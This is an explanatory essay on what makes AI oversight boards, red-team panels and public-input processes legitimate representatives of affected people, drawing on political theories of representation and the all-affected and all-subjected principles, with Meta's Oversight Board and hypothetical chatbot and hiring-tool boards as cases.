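# What makes an oversight body a legitimate representative of people affected by AI

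## The bodies that claim to act for people affected by AI

Companies and governments that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) often bring in outsiders to examine their work. The outsiders may be a permanent board of experts, a team of testers who try to make a system misbehave, or a sample of the public who answer questions about how a chatbot should act. They act, or claim to act, for the people who use the system and for others it affects. Political theorists call acting for others in this way representation, and they disagree about what makes it legitimate. In politics the familiar answer is an election, but few of these bodies have elected members.

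### Three kinds of body

An oversight board is a standing body that reviews a company's or an agency's decisions about a technology and issues rulings or recommendations. Usually the organisation under review sets up the board and pays for it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists jobs such a board could do at an AI company, including reviewing the release of a new model, interpreting the company's ethical principles and advising its directors. Some boards can make decisions that bind the company, but others, such as Microsoft's internal committee on AI ethics, only give advice, which a company can ignore or never ask for. Axon, a maker of police equipment, announced plans for taser-carrying drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned.

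A red-team panel is a group of people who probe an AI system for harmful or faulty behaviour and report what they find. The developer normally invites them, though Schuett and his co-authors note that an ethics board could commission a red team too. The panel needs access to the system. Its findings are not binding, and someone with power over the release decides whether to act on them. Outside evaluators who test the most advanced ("frontier") models for dangerous abilities do a specialised version of this work. The developers Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to let such evaluators work inside their companies. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that more than 100 experts signed a letter in September 2026 asking every frontier company to do the same. The companies still control the conditions of the work, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues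 (2026) observe that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

A public-input process is a survey, consultation or deliberation that collects people's views to shape an AI system or the rules for it. Governments, companies and non-profit groups all run them. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* names several American examples, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI and Engaged California. In an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered rules for a chatbot from a representative sample of US crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay. The result was a written "constitution" for the model. According to *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, this document informed only parts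 of one stage of the model's training.

| | Oversight board | Red-team panel | Public-input process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | Usually the company or agency under review | Usually the developer, sometimes a board or other outside body | A company, a government or a non-profit |
| What goes in | Disputed decisions, appeals, requests for advice | Access to a system, the testers' skill and time | The views of participants |
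| What comes out | Rulings and recommendations | A report of failures | A summary, recommendations or draft rules |
| Whether it binds | Sometimes, if the organisation has agreed to comply | Normally not | Normally not |
| Example | Meta's Oversight Board | Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Collective Constitutional AI |

### Meta's Oversight Board

The board that people cite most often in arguments about AI comes from social media. Facebook, now Meta, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, amid anger over hate speech on its platform during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar and over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which the personal details of millions of accounts changed hands without consent. The company appointed the first 20 members in May 2020, according to Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, and the Board selected its first cases that October. In July 2026 it again had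 20 members (Oversight Board, 2026). Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask for a review, Meta can refer cases itself, and the Board picks which ones to hear. Its rulings on whether a particular post stays up are binding on Meta. Its policy recommendations are not, but Meta has 60 days to respond to them, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's report on its first five years. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by two Board members (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), reports more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part.

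A ruling can put the company's business at risk. In June 2023 the Board told Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents. In the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Kenji Yoshino, who is also a professor of constitutional law, recalled that members thought Hun Sen might expel Facebook from the country in response. Meta took the video down anyway. Yoshino nevertheless thinks the Board's recommendations have mattered more than its rulings, because many rulings correct plain mistakes, while recommendations address the causes. One recommendation led Meta to label AI-generated images and video.

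"Binding" here means Meta has promised to comply. Axios' *Facebook unveils charter for its global content oversight board* (2019) pointed out that the Board could not enforce its decisions and that later executives might drop the commitment. The Board's members say Meta has kept its promise so far.

It is less clear in whose name the Board acts. In its five-year report, the Board takes pride in what it has achieved "on behalf of Meta's users". Meta's *Oversight Board Facts* calls a varied membership critical "to reflect the diversity of the people who use our apps". Both statements sound like claims to represent users. Yet during the consultation on the charter, many participants insisted that "the board is not a parliament" and thought it practically impossible to give every group of users a voice. They wanted each member to serve the whole community of users rather than a particular constituency.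 Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) accepted that the Board could never perfectly represent billions of people. So the members act for users in some sense that remains unclear, without a mandate from them and without claiming to mirror them exactly.

### Why the question has become pressing

During 2026 several members of the Oversight Board urged AI companies to accept similar oversight. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) drew on her experience as a member to assess what effective AI oversight would require. She had earlier objected, in the Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, that the document setting out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave recognises no rights for users. On 1 October the Board followed with an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

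The most explicit proposal came in July from Yoshino and Lemos. They ask for overseers who are "both independent and representative", and they list design terms meant to secure independence but say much less about representation. They want members from diverse geographies and cultures, because AI crosses borders and its overseers need legitimacy in many regions. This diversity is reasonable to want, but it doesn't mean that people in a region chose the member who comes from there or can remove her. They also want the body to control its own membership. This protects it from the company but also prevents the people it is supposed to represent from choosing its members, so independence and representation may conflict.

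These writers have a stake because they belong to the institution they recommend. The Board's future is also unsettled. Meta has committed funds through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). The Board has sought to work with AI companies, but Meta has not moved forward with that process, according to Quartz (2026), which cites Engadget. These facts don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to examine the word "representative" before accepting it.

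AI companies have begun to design their own overseer. OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model is the self-regulatory organisation that supervises brokers in the United States. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies want to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that the brokers' body works only because a federal agency oversees it. More broadly, she objects that a handful of executives and officials are making decisions for everyone else, and that nobody elected the executives.

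Austin cites polls in which 57% of Americans favour immediate federal regulation of AI and 86% support independent safety standards even if they slow development. The polls are good evidence that people want someone to check the companies, but not that they would accept a private board in that role. The 57% were asking for action by a government they can vote out.

A harsher view is that such bodies do damage by looking democratic. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* calls ethics boards, stakeholder roundtables and public forums "participation-washing" because companies and governments use them to collect criticism while keeping full control of the outcome. *Let the Public Govern AI*, also from Tech Policy Press, concludes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough", even though its writers have their own platform for online deliberation at Stanford.

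### Legitimacy and the other basic terms

The word "legitimate" has two meanings. A body has normative legitimacy if reasons support its right to its role, and perceived legitimacy if people believe it has that right. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses the perceived sense, which he defines as a widespread belief among people subject to power that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. He separates this from whether an AI system works well, and thinks that even a perfectly benevolent system could face a crisis of legitimacy.

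Either kind of legitimacy can exist without the other. A board might win people's trust through good publicity without deserving it, or have an excellent claim to its role but remain unknown to nearly everyone it serves. The second case is a real possibility for a body of 20 people overseeing platforms with billions of users.

Perceived legitimacy also depends on who is asked. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the Oversight Board from inside Facebook while the company was creating it, said in the podcast with Frazier and colleagues that many once-sceptical groups that deal with the Board had come to love it. But Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reported that a coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and other groups called on the Board's members to resign after Meta changed its fact-checking and moderation policies without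 the Board's input. Both judgements come from organised groups that follow the Board closely, so they are weak evidence of what ordinary users, who may not have heard of it, think.

Users are the people who use an AI system. Third parties are people the system affects who neither use it nor buy it. If an employer buys software that scores video interviews, and the software marks down a candidate for making too little eye contact, the employer is the customer and the candidate is a third party. Social media affects third parties too. One Oversight Board case concerned a video that showed and identified men in Nigeria who had been beaten for allegedly being gay. The men had a strong interest in the Board's decision even if they had never used Facebook.

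Selection determines who sits on a body, while authorization gives those people the standing to act for others. An election does both at once, which is perhaps why they are easy to confuse. Facebook selected the Board's first 20 members in 2020, but whether a company can authorize anyone to act for its users is a separate question.

Accountability means that a representative must explain its conduct to the people it represents and that they can sanction it. The power to sanction is often missing. A Just Security essay, for instance, calls for overseers independent of both governments and corporations and "answerable only to the public interest". But only people can question or dismiss a board member, and they disagree about where the public interest lies. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* concludes that without agreement on what the public interest requires, it matters all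 the more who decides, how they resolve disagreements and how they account for the result.

The people affected by AI did not choose these bodies, so the bodies need some other basis for speaking for them. Yoshino answers critics of the Oversight Board by asking "compared to what?" He argues that the Board has a view into Meta that nobody else outside the company has, that it has not held back regulation, and that its users are better off with it than without it. He may well be right, but his argument is that the Board is useful, and a body can be useful without representing anyone. Abiri draws a related distinction about court-like bodies such as the Board. He argues that good procedure can help justify how a platform moderates speech, but cannot explain why that company, or the board it created, should hold such power.

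## When standing in for others is representation, and when it is legitimate

A board can represent people without having much right to do so. Political theorists therefore distinguish what makes someone a representative from what makes that representative legitimate. Older theories focused on elected politicians and could mostly treat the two questions together, because an election was supposed to answer both.

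### Pitkin's four views

Most discussions start from *The Concept of Representation* (1967), in which the political theorist Hanna Pitkin examined how people ordinarily use the word. In its simplest sense, representing people means "making present again" those who are absent. Pitkin distinguished four views of how one person can do this for another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out: formalistic, symbolic, descriptive and substantive.

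A hypothetical case helps show how all four apply. A company has a companion chatbot, a program that people talk to when they are lonely, with 50 million users. After some bad press, the company sets up an oversight board. It picks the fifteen members, pays them through a separate fund and promises to obey their rulings on users' complaints. The members come from twelve countries, and eight are women. Nearly all are professors, lawyers or former officials, and none has ever relied on a chatbot for comfort.

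Under the formalistic view, representation depends on the representative's position, which includes both authorization and accountability. The board's members hold an office, but the company issued their charter and letters of appointment. Users had no part in the appointments and cannot remove anyone, so the members fail both tests as representatives of users. Passing would not show much about their work, because the formalistic view has no standard for how well a representative behaves, and even an elected member who did no work would pass.

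On the symbolic view, a representative stands for people through what she means to them, roughly as a monarch stands for a country. The test is how far they accept her. Suppose the board's chair is a well-loved novelist who has written about her own loneliness, and most users say in a survey that they are glad she is there. The board would then pass the test even if it had never issued a ruling.

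Descriptive representation depends on how much a body resembles the people it represents. The board resembles the users a good deal in sex and nationality but hardly at all in occupation or experience with the product. Someone has to decide which traits matter before anyone can judge whether the board represents the users in this sense.

The substantive view concerns what representatives do. Nuske (2020), in *Who gets to judge?*, quotes Pitkin's formula for it: "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". Suppose the board orders the company to stop the chatbot from pleading with people who try to end a conversation, and thousands of users then write in to complain that their companion has gone cold. Some theorists identify people's interests with the preferences they express, and others use an objective standard. The board meets the objective standard if the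 pleading was bad for people, but it may well fail the preference standard.

So the same fifteen people fail the formalistic test, pass the symbolic one, half pass the descriptive one and get a disputed result on the substantive one. A reform can improve the result on one test and worsen it on another. If the company replaced the professors with users drawn by lot, the board would resemble its constituency much more, but users still couldn't vote out a bad member, and a member who leaves after a year has little to fear from them anyway. Pitkin noticed that descriptive representation conflicts with accountability. She called representation paradoxical because different views of it can require contradictory actions from the same representative, and she never quite explained how those views fit together.

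She advised clarifying which view of representation is being used, since people often argue about representatives while applying different standards. In the case of Meta's Oversight Board, Meta makes a descriptive claim when it speaks of a membership that reflects its users, while the Board makes a substantive one when it takes pride in what it has achieved for them. A critic who asks who chose the members is making a formalistic complaint, which neither a more varied membership nor a better record of rulings would answer.

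### Representation without elections

Pitkin described representation largely as a relation in which principals authorise an agent who answers to them, and elections were the obvious way to secure both authorisation and accountability. But many unelected organisations also act for people. In 2000 The Economist asked "Who elected Oxfam?" about the charities and protest groups that had disrupted world trade talks. *Who Elected Oxfam?* (Montanaro 2018) recounts that the magazine thought the answer, nobody, settled the matter. Several theorists have tried to explain what such groups are doing, if it is not quite what members of parliament do.

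Andrew Rehfeld's *Towards a General Theory of Political Representation* (2006) gives the simplest answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a representative is a person whom the relevant audience accepts as one. An ambassador from a dictatorship represents her country at the United Nations because the other states accept her credentials, whatever her compatriots think of her. Elected politicians also fit the definition, since a parliament seats whoever wins under its rules. The definition doesn't settle whether the dictator's ambassador ought to be there.

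Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2010) examines what happens before anyone accepts a representative. It treats representation as something people do by making claims, each with five parts. In Nuske's account of the book, a maker puts forward a subject, which stands for an object, which relates to a referent, and the maker offers the whole claim to an audience. In the example of the imagined board, the company is the maker, because it announces that the board will speak for users. The fifteen members are the subject, and the 50 million actual people are the referent. The object is a picture of those people, for instance as sensible adults who want honesty from a machine and a quick way to complain. The audience is whoever the company hopes will believe the claim.

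Saward's account is useful because it separates the object (the group as portrayed) from the referent (the actual people). Fifty million people disagree with one another, so anyone who speaks for them has to be selective, and Saward compares the result to a painter's portrait. *Claims of Representation* (Guasti and Geissel, 2021) gives an example from Frankfurt, where an elected Council of Foreigners asked for women-only hours at the public pools. The request implied that Muslim women among the city's foreigners had an interest in swimming without men. Perhaps they did, but this was the council's portrayal, and some of the women may not have recognised themselves in it.

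Guasti and Geissel also found that claims of representation are often incomplete in practice. Few people say "I represent these people, and here is my connection to them". Many speak for a value instead, such as justice or freedom. Users can object if a board wrongly claims to speak for them, but no particular group can do the same when a board claims to speak for human rights or the public interest, because the board's link to any actual people is indirect. An AI board that wants to avoid questions about its mandate therefore has a reason to prefer the abstract kind of claim, even if its members are sincere about the value.

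Montanaro calls people and groups who make such claims outside elections and government "self-appointed representatives". She says that representing people politically means making them perceptible and relevant to those who will decide something about them. She is best known for the idea of a "dual constituency". In elections, the voters who choose a member are normally also, for the most part, the people who live with the results. Outside elections, they can be different groups. The authorising constituency is the people whose choice, money or recognition gives a body its position, and the affected constituency is the people whose interests its decisions affect. When a charity campaigns on famine, donors in rich countries authorise it and hungry people elsewhere are affected.

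Montanaro thinks that self-appointed representatives can be good for democracy. Her dissertation, *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives* (2010), starts from the norm that people should have some say in decisions that may affect them. Electoral districts leave out many of these people. A self-appointed representative can speak for them, but she can also come to favour the interests of whoever funds her.

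### Representatives who never asked for the job

The philosopher Wendy Salkin thinks that Rehfeld, Saward and Montanaro leave out a large part of representation, because they all picture a representative who in some way steps forward. *Speaking for Others* (Salkin, 2024) studies what she calls informal political representatives. An audience treats them as speaking or acting for others on public matters, although no systematic election or selection procedure gave them that role. For example, a woman may go to a council meeting to complain about her own street. If the councillors treat her as speaking for the neighbourhood, she has become its representative, perhaps without noticing.

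Members of an oversight board can fit this definition even though companies select them by a procedure, often an elaborate one. According to an earlier article, *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (Salkin, 2021), formal representation requires that the people to be represented carry out the procedure themselves or through officials they elected. A company's nomination committee doesn't meet this condition. One person can also be both a formal and an informal representative. Martin Luther King formally represented the Montgomery Improvement Association, which organised the city's bus boycott, and informally represented Black people in Montgomery generally. Similarly, a board member may hold a formal post under the company's charter while representing users only informally.

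The 2021 article lists signs that an audience has given someone the role of representative. The audience attributes the person's statements to the whole group, treats the person as a credible source about the group, relies on the person to learn what its members want, or invites the person to stand in for them. Not all of these signs need to be present. If a company asks six nurses to probe a medical chatbot for errors and then records that "clinicians found the answers acceptable", it has made the nurses representatives of clinicians, even though they came to test software.

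Salkin argues that an audience can make someone a representative even when it is mistaken to treat her as one. Her example is Ambor, a student who grew up in Jamaica and has only recently moved to the United States. In a seminar on growing up Black in America, Ambor's fourteen white classmates turn to her to speak for Black American students, although they know where she comes from. One could object that she does not really represent those students. Salkin agrees that the classmates have made a bad mistake, but replies that Ambor still represents Black American students to them, because what she says will now shape what they believe about that group. Salkin calls this the power to influence, and Ambor would have it even if we denied that she was a representative.

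This seems right as a description of how influence works. But if a roomful of ignorant people can make someone a representative, being one is almost no recommendation. When Yoshino and Lemos ask for "representative" AI overseers, they presumably want more than overseers whom somebody treats as representatives.

### When the company is the audience

In Montanaro's main examples, the audience had not created the representative. The World Bank brought Oxfam into its talks on debt relief as a voice for the world's poor, but Oxfam already had its own supporters and could have taken its case elsewhere. By contrast, an AI company that sets up its own board writes the charter, chooses the first members and supplies the money, so it belongs to the authorising constituency and may be nearly all of it. The company makes the claim of representation when it announces whom the board speaks for, and it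 is also the audience that accepts the claim when it listens to the board. The affected constituency, made up of users and third parties, may have no part in any of this.

Under both Rehfeld's and Salkin's definitions, such a board represents users before the company if the company sincerely treats it that way. This does not show that the board is legitimate. Montanaro writes that decision-makers can recognise a representative "without reference to qualifications or legitimacy". She notes that the European Commission considers the views of outside organisations without requiring them to show their credentials for representing anyone. A company's acceptance of a board it designed itself is even weaker evidence of legitimacy, because the Commission did not create those organisations, while the company could design a board it would find acceptable.

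An audience can also pretend to regard someone as a representative. In January 1956, seven weeks into the Montgomery bus boycott, the mayor met three little-known Black ministers from outside the association that ran it. He then told the press that there was a settlement, with ten front seats on each bus for white passengers and ten rear seats for Black ones. The mayor knew who spoke for the boycotters, because he had been negotiating with King. According to *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, he did not take the ministers for representatives, but he made newspaper readers more likely to do so. An AI company in a dispute with voice actors over the use of their recordings could do something similar by announcing that its own artists' panel had approved the terms and letting journalists and regulators conclude that the panel spoke for the actors.

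Salkin thinks that audiences therefore have duties. Before treating someone as a spokesperson, an audience should consider whether she knows enough to speak for the group, whether she is willing to, and whether the group's own members regard her as speaking for them. It should also be wary of relying on another audience's judgement, which may be mistaken and may exclude newer voices. A company that took these duties seriously would have to ask users what they thought of its board, even if the company itself was satisfied with it. The caution about relying on another audience also applies to any AI company that adopts Meta's model because Meta accepts it.

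Acceptance by the company still matters. A group of users with an excellent mandate cannot represent anyone where decisions are made if the company won't listen to it, and its members might reasonably prefer a flawed board that the company obeys. The group can also seek an audience other than the company. In Salkin's account, a person represents a group only to those who regard her as its representative. The Oversight Board may therefore represent users to Meta but not to the advocacy groups that called on its members to resign.

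Saward argues in *Making Representations* that acceptance can give a claim to represent others "a measure of democratic legitimation" if it comes from an appropriate constituency under certain conditions. A company is hardly the appropriate constituency for a claim to represent its users. Nuske thinks that the authorising and affected constituencies should judge a claim, and that researchers should find out how far the two coincide. When a company creates the board, they may barely overlap.

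### Duties and complaints

A board with no mandate from users can still help or harm them, and Salkin bases its obligations on that power. She distinguishes de facto representatives, who have influence because an audience listens to them, from authorised representatives, who also have the group's permission. That permission gives them powers an audience cannot confer, such as making commitments in the group's name.

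Salkin illustrates the danger with Booker T. Washington, the Black educator who told a mixed audience in Atlanta in 1895 that the wisest of his race thought agitation for social equality "the extremest folly". He then pledged Black Americans' patience to white southerners, who could act on the pledge whether or not Black Americans had agreed to it. Similarly, an AI board might tell a company that users will accept the reuse of their conversations for training in return for a free service. The company may change its policy the next day, even though the users have not consented.

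Salkin argues that informal representatives should act somewhat democratically towards the group they represent: consult its members, be open with them, tolerate dissent and welcome criticism. They should also pursue justice for the group in their dealings with the wider society. Salkin allows consultation to come before or after the representative speaks, and to go through proxies. An oversight board would need this flexibility, because it could not consult 50 million people before each ruling. Salkin also accepts that people who never sought the role can have grounds for refusing some of its burdens, but it would be hard for paid board members who accepted their seats to refuse on those grounds.

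When representatives fall short, the people they represent have what Salkin calls legitimate complaints, which she sorts into three types. Content complaints are about what a representative said or did, including its bad consequences. If the imagined board wrongly tells the company that users don't mind advertisements inside intimate conversations, those users have a content complaint.

Procedural complaints concern how a representative does the job, such as by favouring some members of the group over others. Salkin discusses an old criticism of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the civil rights organisation that King led, that its founders concentrated on the vote and on dignified treatment in public places, while many sharecroppers could barely afford a bus fare even after desegregation. Yet people widely took the organisation to speak for Black southerners as a whole. A board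 for a chatbot could easily make a similar mistake if it heard mainly from articulate English speakers with time to file appeals.

Power complaints can arise even when the representative says nothing false and favours no one. The musician Bono campaigned on AIDS and debt in Africa, and said he represented the poorest and most vulnerable people. The journalist George Monbiot objected that world leaders who saw Bono as the representative of the poor no longer invited the poor themselves. Salkin calls this displacement. Displacement is a serious risk for AI boards, because a company that already has an official representative of users has an excuse not to hear from patients, gig workers or parents who turn up uninvited. Good rulings would not resolve this complaint, and might strengthen the company's excuse.

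### Courts, experts and trustees

Perhaps, though, the whole approach is mistaken. Litigants don't expect a judge to resemble them, and patients don't elect the pharmacologist who tests their medicine. In *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, a 2014 article on aid charities, the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein says it is "beside the point" that no one elected Oxfam. Defenders of AI oversight bodies could similarly say that these bodies have a different kind of legitimacy, like that of a court, an expert panel or a trustee.

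The case for this is strong. A board that hears appeals should apply published rules equally to popular and unpopular people, and a member who campaigned for users' votes might do that badly. Judges also account for themselves without elections, by giving reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge treats US Supreme Court opinions as this purely explanatory kind of accountability. The argument for experts is simpler. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is a question of fact, and a representative sample of the public would not help answer it. A trustee is supposed to use her own judgement for other people's benefit, including when they have not thought about the matter or want something that will hurt them.

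The most developed version of the argument is in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), where the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane considered international bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which no world electorate chose or could choose. They thought it unreasonable to demand that such institutions be fully democratic. They argued that an institution of this kind should instead respect the least controversial human rights, bring benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and keep to its own stated procedures and goals. It should also be open enough for outsiders to check and contest whether it does these things. A company board could in principle meet all these conditions. Yoshino in effect appeals to the condition about benefits when asking of the Oversight Board, "compared to what?"

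But Buchanan and Keohane also required the continuing consent of democratic states, which gives voters indirect influence over the institution. A board created by a company lacks this link to voters. The comparison with courts fails for the same reason. Salkin counts judges as formal representatives because voters elect them or elected officials appoint them, and the law they apply comes largely from legislatures. A company board gets its authority only from the company, and the rules it applies are often the company's own.

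The expert analogy works for factual questions. Testers can report how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. But deciding how much of it to tolerate, in exchange for free advice to people who cannot afford a doctor, means deciding whose interests should give way, and a toxicologist's training does not settle that. Political theorists have long treated the trustee as one kind of representative, in contrast to the delegate, who follows instructions. Someone still has to appoint the trustee and be able to stop her if she serves herself.

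These limits would matter less if the bodies didn't claim to act for users. A board could say that it applies Meta's rules and human-rights standards impartially and represents nobody, and outsiders could then judge it as they judge an arbitrator. But once its members say that they act on behalf of users, they have made representation one of their goals. Buchanan and Keohane's condition about keeping to stated goals then makes it fair to examine whether they do represent users. The claim may also reassure legislators or lead the company to stop listening to others.

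Montanaro gives another reason to treat such bodies as representatives. Otherwise, their obligations may be mainly to their funders, and the people they speak for lose the standing to complain. This is a considerable danger for a board funded by a company.

An oversight body may also become a representative without ever claiming to be one. Salkin's *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* gives the example of a scholar who studies tornado damage in one neighbourhood for years, gives talks about it and gradually finds that audiences take her to speak for the residents. The same could happen to a panel of AI testers if people at hearings repeatedly cite its reports as the view of "the public". The panel's members would then need to correct that impression or accept the duties of a representative.

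The court and the expert panel are good models for an oversight body when it applies settled rules to cases or finds out what a system does, but poor ones when it chooses between groups with opposed interests or tells its audience what users want.

### What to ask of a body that speaks for others

No single theory sets a threshold for legitimate representation, but together they provide questions to ask about an oversight board, a red-team panel or a public-input process.

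- For whom does the body claim to speak, and whom do its decisions affect? A board for users may leave out third parties who bear much of the harm.
- How did its members get their places, and in which respects do they need to resemble the people they speak for?
- Who authorised it, and did affected people have a real chance to refuse?
- Which complaints and questions does it take up, and who decides that?
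- When people give their views, what happens between the answers they gave and the rule or ruling that comes out?
- When testers probe a system for harm, do they know the risks that other people face, or only those they can imagine for themselves?
- Can the represented demand an explanation and impose a sanction, and can the body defy the company that pays for it?

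## Who counts as represented

Montanaro's affected constituency is everyone whose interests a body's decisions affect, and for most AI systems nobody has a list of those people. Companies know who holds an account, so they tend to speak of users, but a system can affect people who have never used it just as much. Democratic theorists use two main principles to decide who should have a say in a decision, and these lead to very different conclusions about software that one organisation uses on other people.

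### Affected or subjected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim of Roman law in the Codex of Justinian. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave it its modern form in 1970. He thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion available, but almost immediately began to worry about its implications. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results affected them so profoundly. Dahl was thinking only of governments, but many theorists now extend the principle to companies and charities. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI, claiming that every person and community affected by AI systems has a right to help govern them.

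It is hard to say who is affected, though. The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), compared several ways to define this group. One is to count the people a decision actually affects, but nobody can identify them until the decision has been made. Gillerke (2022), in *Voice and Vote*, illustrates this with social housing. If a city decides against building it, poorer tenants suffer; if the city goes ahead, estate agents may lose the higher prices they hoped for. Who is affected therefore depends on the outcome, which itself depends on who took part. Counting everyone whom a decision will probably affect avoids this circularity, but someone then has to decide how probable the effect must be. Goodin ended up including anyone whom "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda" might affect, which could mean everyone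 in the world.

The all-subjected principle is narrower, giving a say in making a rule only to the people it binds. The usual justification is that governments may command people and punish disobedience only if those people share in making the commands. Goodin objected with the example of a German law that makes factories build chimneys so tall that their smoke comes down in Scandinavia. Under the principle, the Scandinavians get no vote because the law doesn't bind them. This objection need not much trouble the principle's defenders, who can say that the Germans ought to take Scandinavian interests into account, but that only people who have to obey German law are entitled to a share in making it.

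### Who decides who decides

Someone has to apply these principles. If a group should decide democratically who belongs to it, it must first determine who can vote on that question. An earlier vote could settle this, but that vote needs voters too, and so on without end. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) argue that this regress has a solution. Others are less hopeful. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, quotes F. G. Whelan's view that democracy is a method for making group decisions, and so presupposes that the group exists. Arrhenius observes that an Irish nationalist and a Unionist can both be dedicated democrats. Each can call for a vote, because they disagree about whose votes to count.

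In practice, the people are usually whoever ended up inside the border through historical events. Näsström's *The Legitimacy of the People* (2007) argues that the make-up of the people needs to be justified, just as a government does. She writes that theorists who leave the question to history surrender it to "the arbitrary and asymmetrical forces of the present".

She was writing about states, but her criticism fits companies at least as well. An AI product's users are the people the company found worth serving, in the languages it chose to support. If a board takes "our users" as its constituency, the company's sales choices have determined whom the board represents, and nobody has had to defend that result. Gillerke suggests that democracies stop looking for a correct initial list of members and keep revising who belongs to the people. A board could do the same by hearing from people who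 argue that it has left them out. The company might still control the decision, but it would have to respond to their arguments.

### A tool that screens job applicants

Suppose a software firm sells a hiring tool to a supermarket chain with 100 jobs to fill. The chain pays a recruitment agency to run the tool, and the agency chooses the settings. About 5,000 people apply. The tool scores them, and a human sees only the top 500. The agency also runs the tool over 40,000 old CVs in its files to find people worth inviting. Anyone who scores badly there never learns that there was a job or that software ruled her out. The software firm has an oversight board, which must decide whether the tool may keep marking people down for gaps of more than a year in their work history.

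The chain likes the penalty because it believes people with employment gaps leave sooner. The agency earns a fee for each vacancy it fills, so it cares mostly about speed and would resist any change that made its staff read more applications. The applicants don't agree among themselves. Only 500 go through, so the penalty hurts someone who took three years off to nurse a parent and helps a rival with an unbroken record. The people in the files would like to know that the agency considered them at all. Their interests also clash with the applicants', because everyone the agency invites is another competitor.

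| | All-subjected, strict reading | All-subjected, wide reading | All-affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket chain (buyer) | Included | Included | Included |
| Recruitment agency (operator) | Included | Included | Included |
| Applicants | Left out | Included | Included |
| People in the files who never learn of it | Left out | Included | Included |
| Applicants' families, future job-seekers | Left out | Left out | Included if possible effects count |

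Strictly speaking, the board's rule binds only the chain and the agency, whose contracts oblige them to follow it. But Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, notes that the principle has many formulations, which often amount to different versions of it. A wide version could include anyone whose case a rule decides, which would bring in the applicants and the people in the files. A defender of the strict version might answer that a refusal from one supermarket is not much like a command from a government, since the applicant can try elsewhere. This is a fair answer unless most large employers in her town have bought the same tool.

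The all-affected principle includes everyone listed in the table, but if they all had equal votes, people with almost nothing to lose could outvote people whose livelihoods were at stake.

### Voice, votes and stakes

People can have a say without having a vote. Gillerke proposes that people affected by a decision should have a voice, meaning that those who decide must hear and consider them, and that people bound by it should have a vote. In his example, his partner has to look at his haircut, so he should listen to her, but she can't force a style on him. If they agree to get the same haircut, they need equal votes. This division is sensible for friends and perhaps for states, but in the hiring case, on the strict reading, it would give votes to the chain and the agency and let the applicants only submit comments.

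Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), would instead give people power in proportion to their stakes. A person's stake is how much the choice between the available options affects her interests, understood broadly as how well her life goes. Strong feelings alone don't add to it. On their view, one person, one vote is right for general elections, where stakes are roughly equal, but wrong where stakes are very unequal, because it lets people with little at stake overrule someone whose life the decision could ruin. They think giving her only an equal vote in such cases shows her less respect than giving her more power would. The same rule also settles who belongs in the group, since everyone with a stake, and no one else, gets some power.

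As an example with invented numbers, suppose the board puts the career-gap penalty to a vote of the chain, the agency and 100 applicants, 40 of whom have gaps. Dropping the penalty would cost the chain 30 units of well-being and the agency 20. Each applicant with a gap would gain 2 units, and each of the other 60 would lose 0.3. The proposal to drop the penalty fails by 62 to 40 if each party has one vote, but passes by 80 to 68 if votes are weighted by stakes.

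Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general result of this kind. Let I(x) measure how well option x serves a person's interests, and let f be a function that counts a gain for more the worse off she is. Give each person a weight of |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))| in the choice between x and y, and assume that everyone votes for her own interests. The weighted majority then always prefers the option with the larger total of f(I) across the voters, because each person's weight is the size of her gain or loss in f(I). Majorities therefore cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as they can when every vote counts the same.

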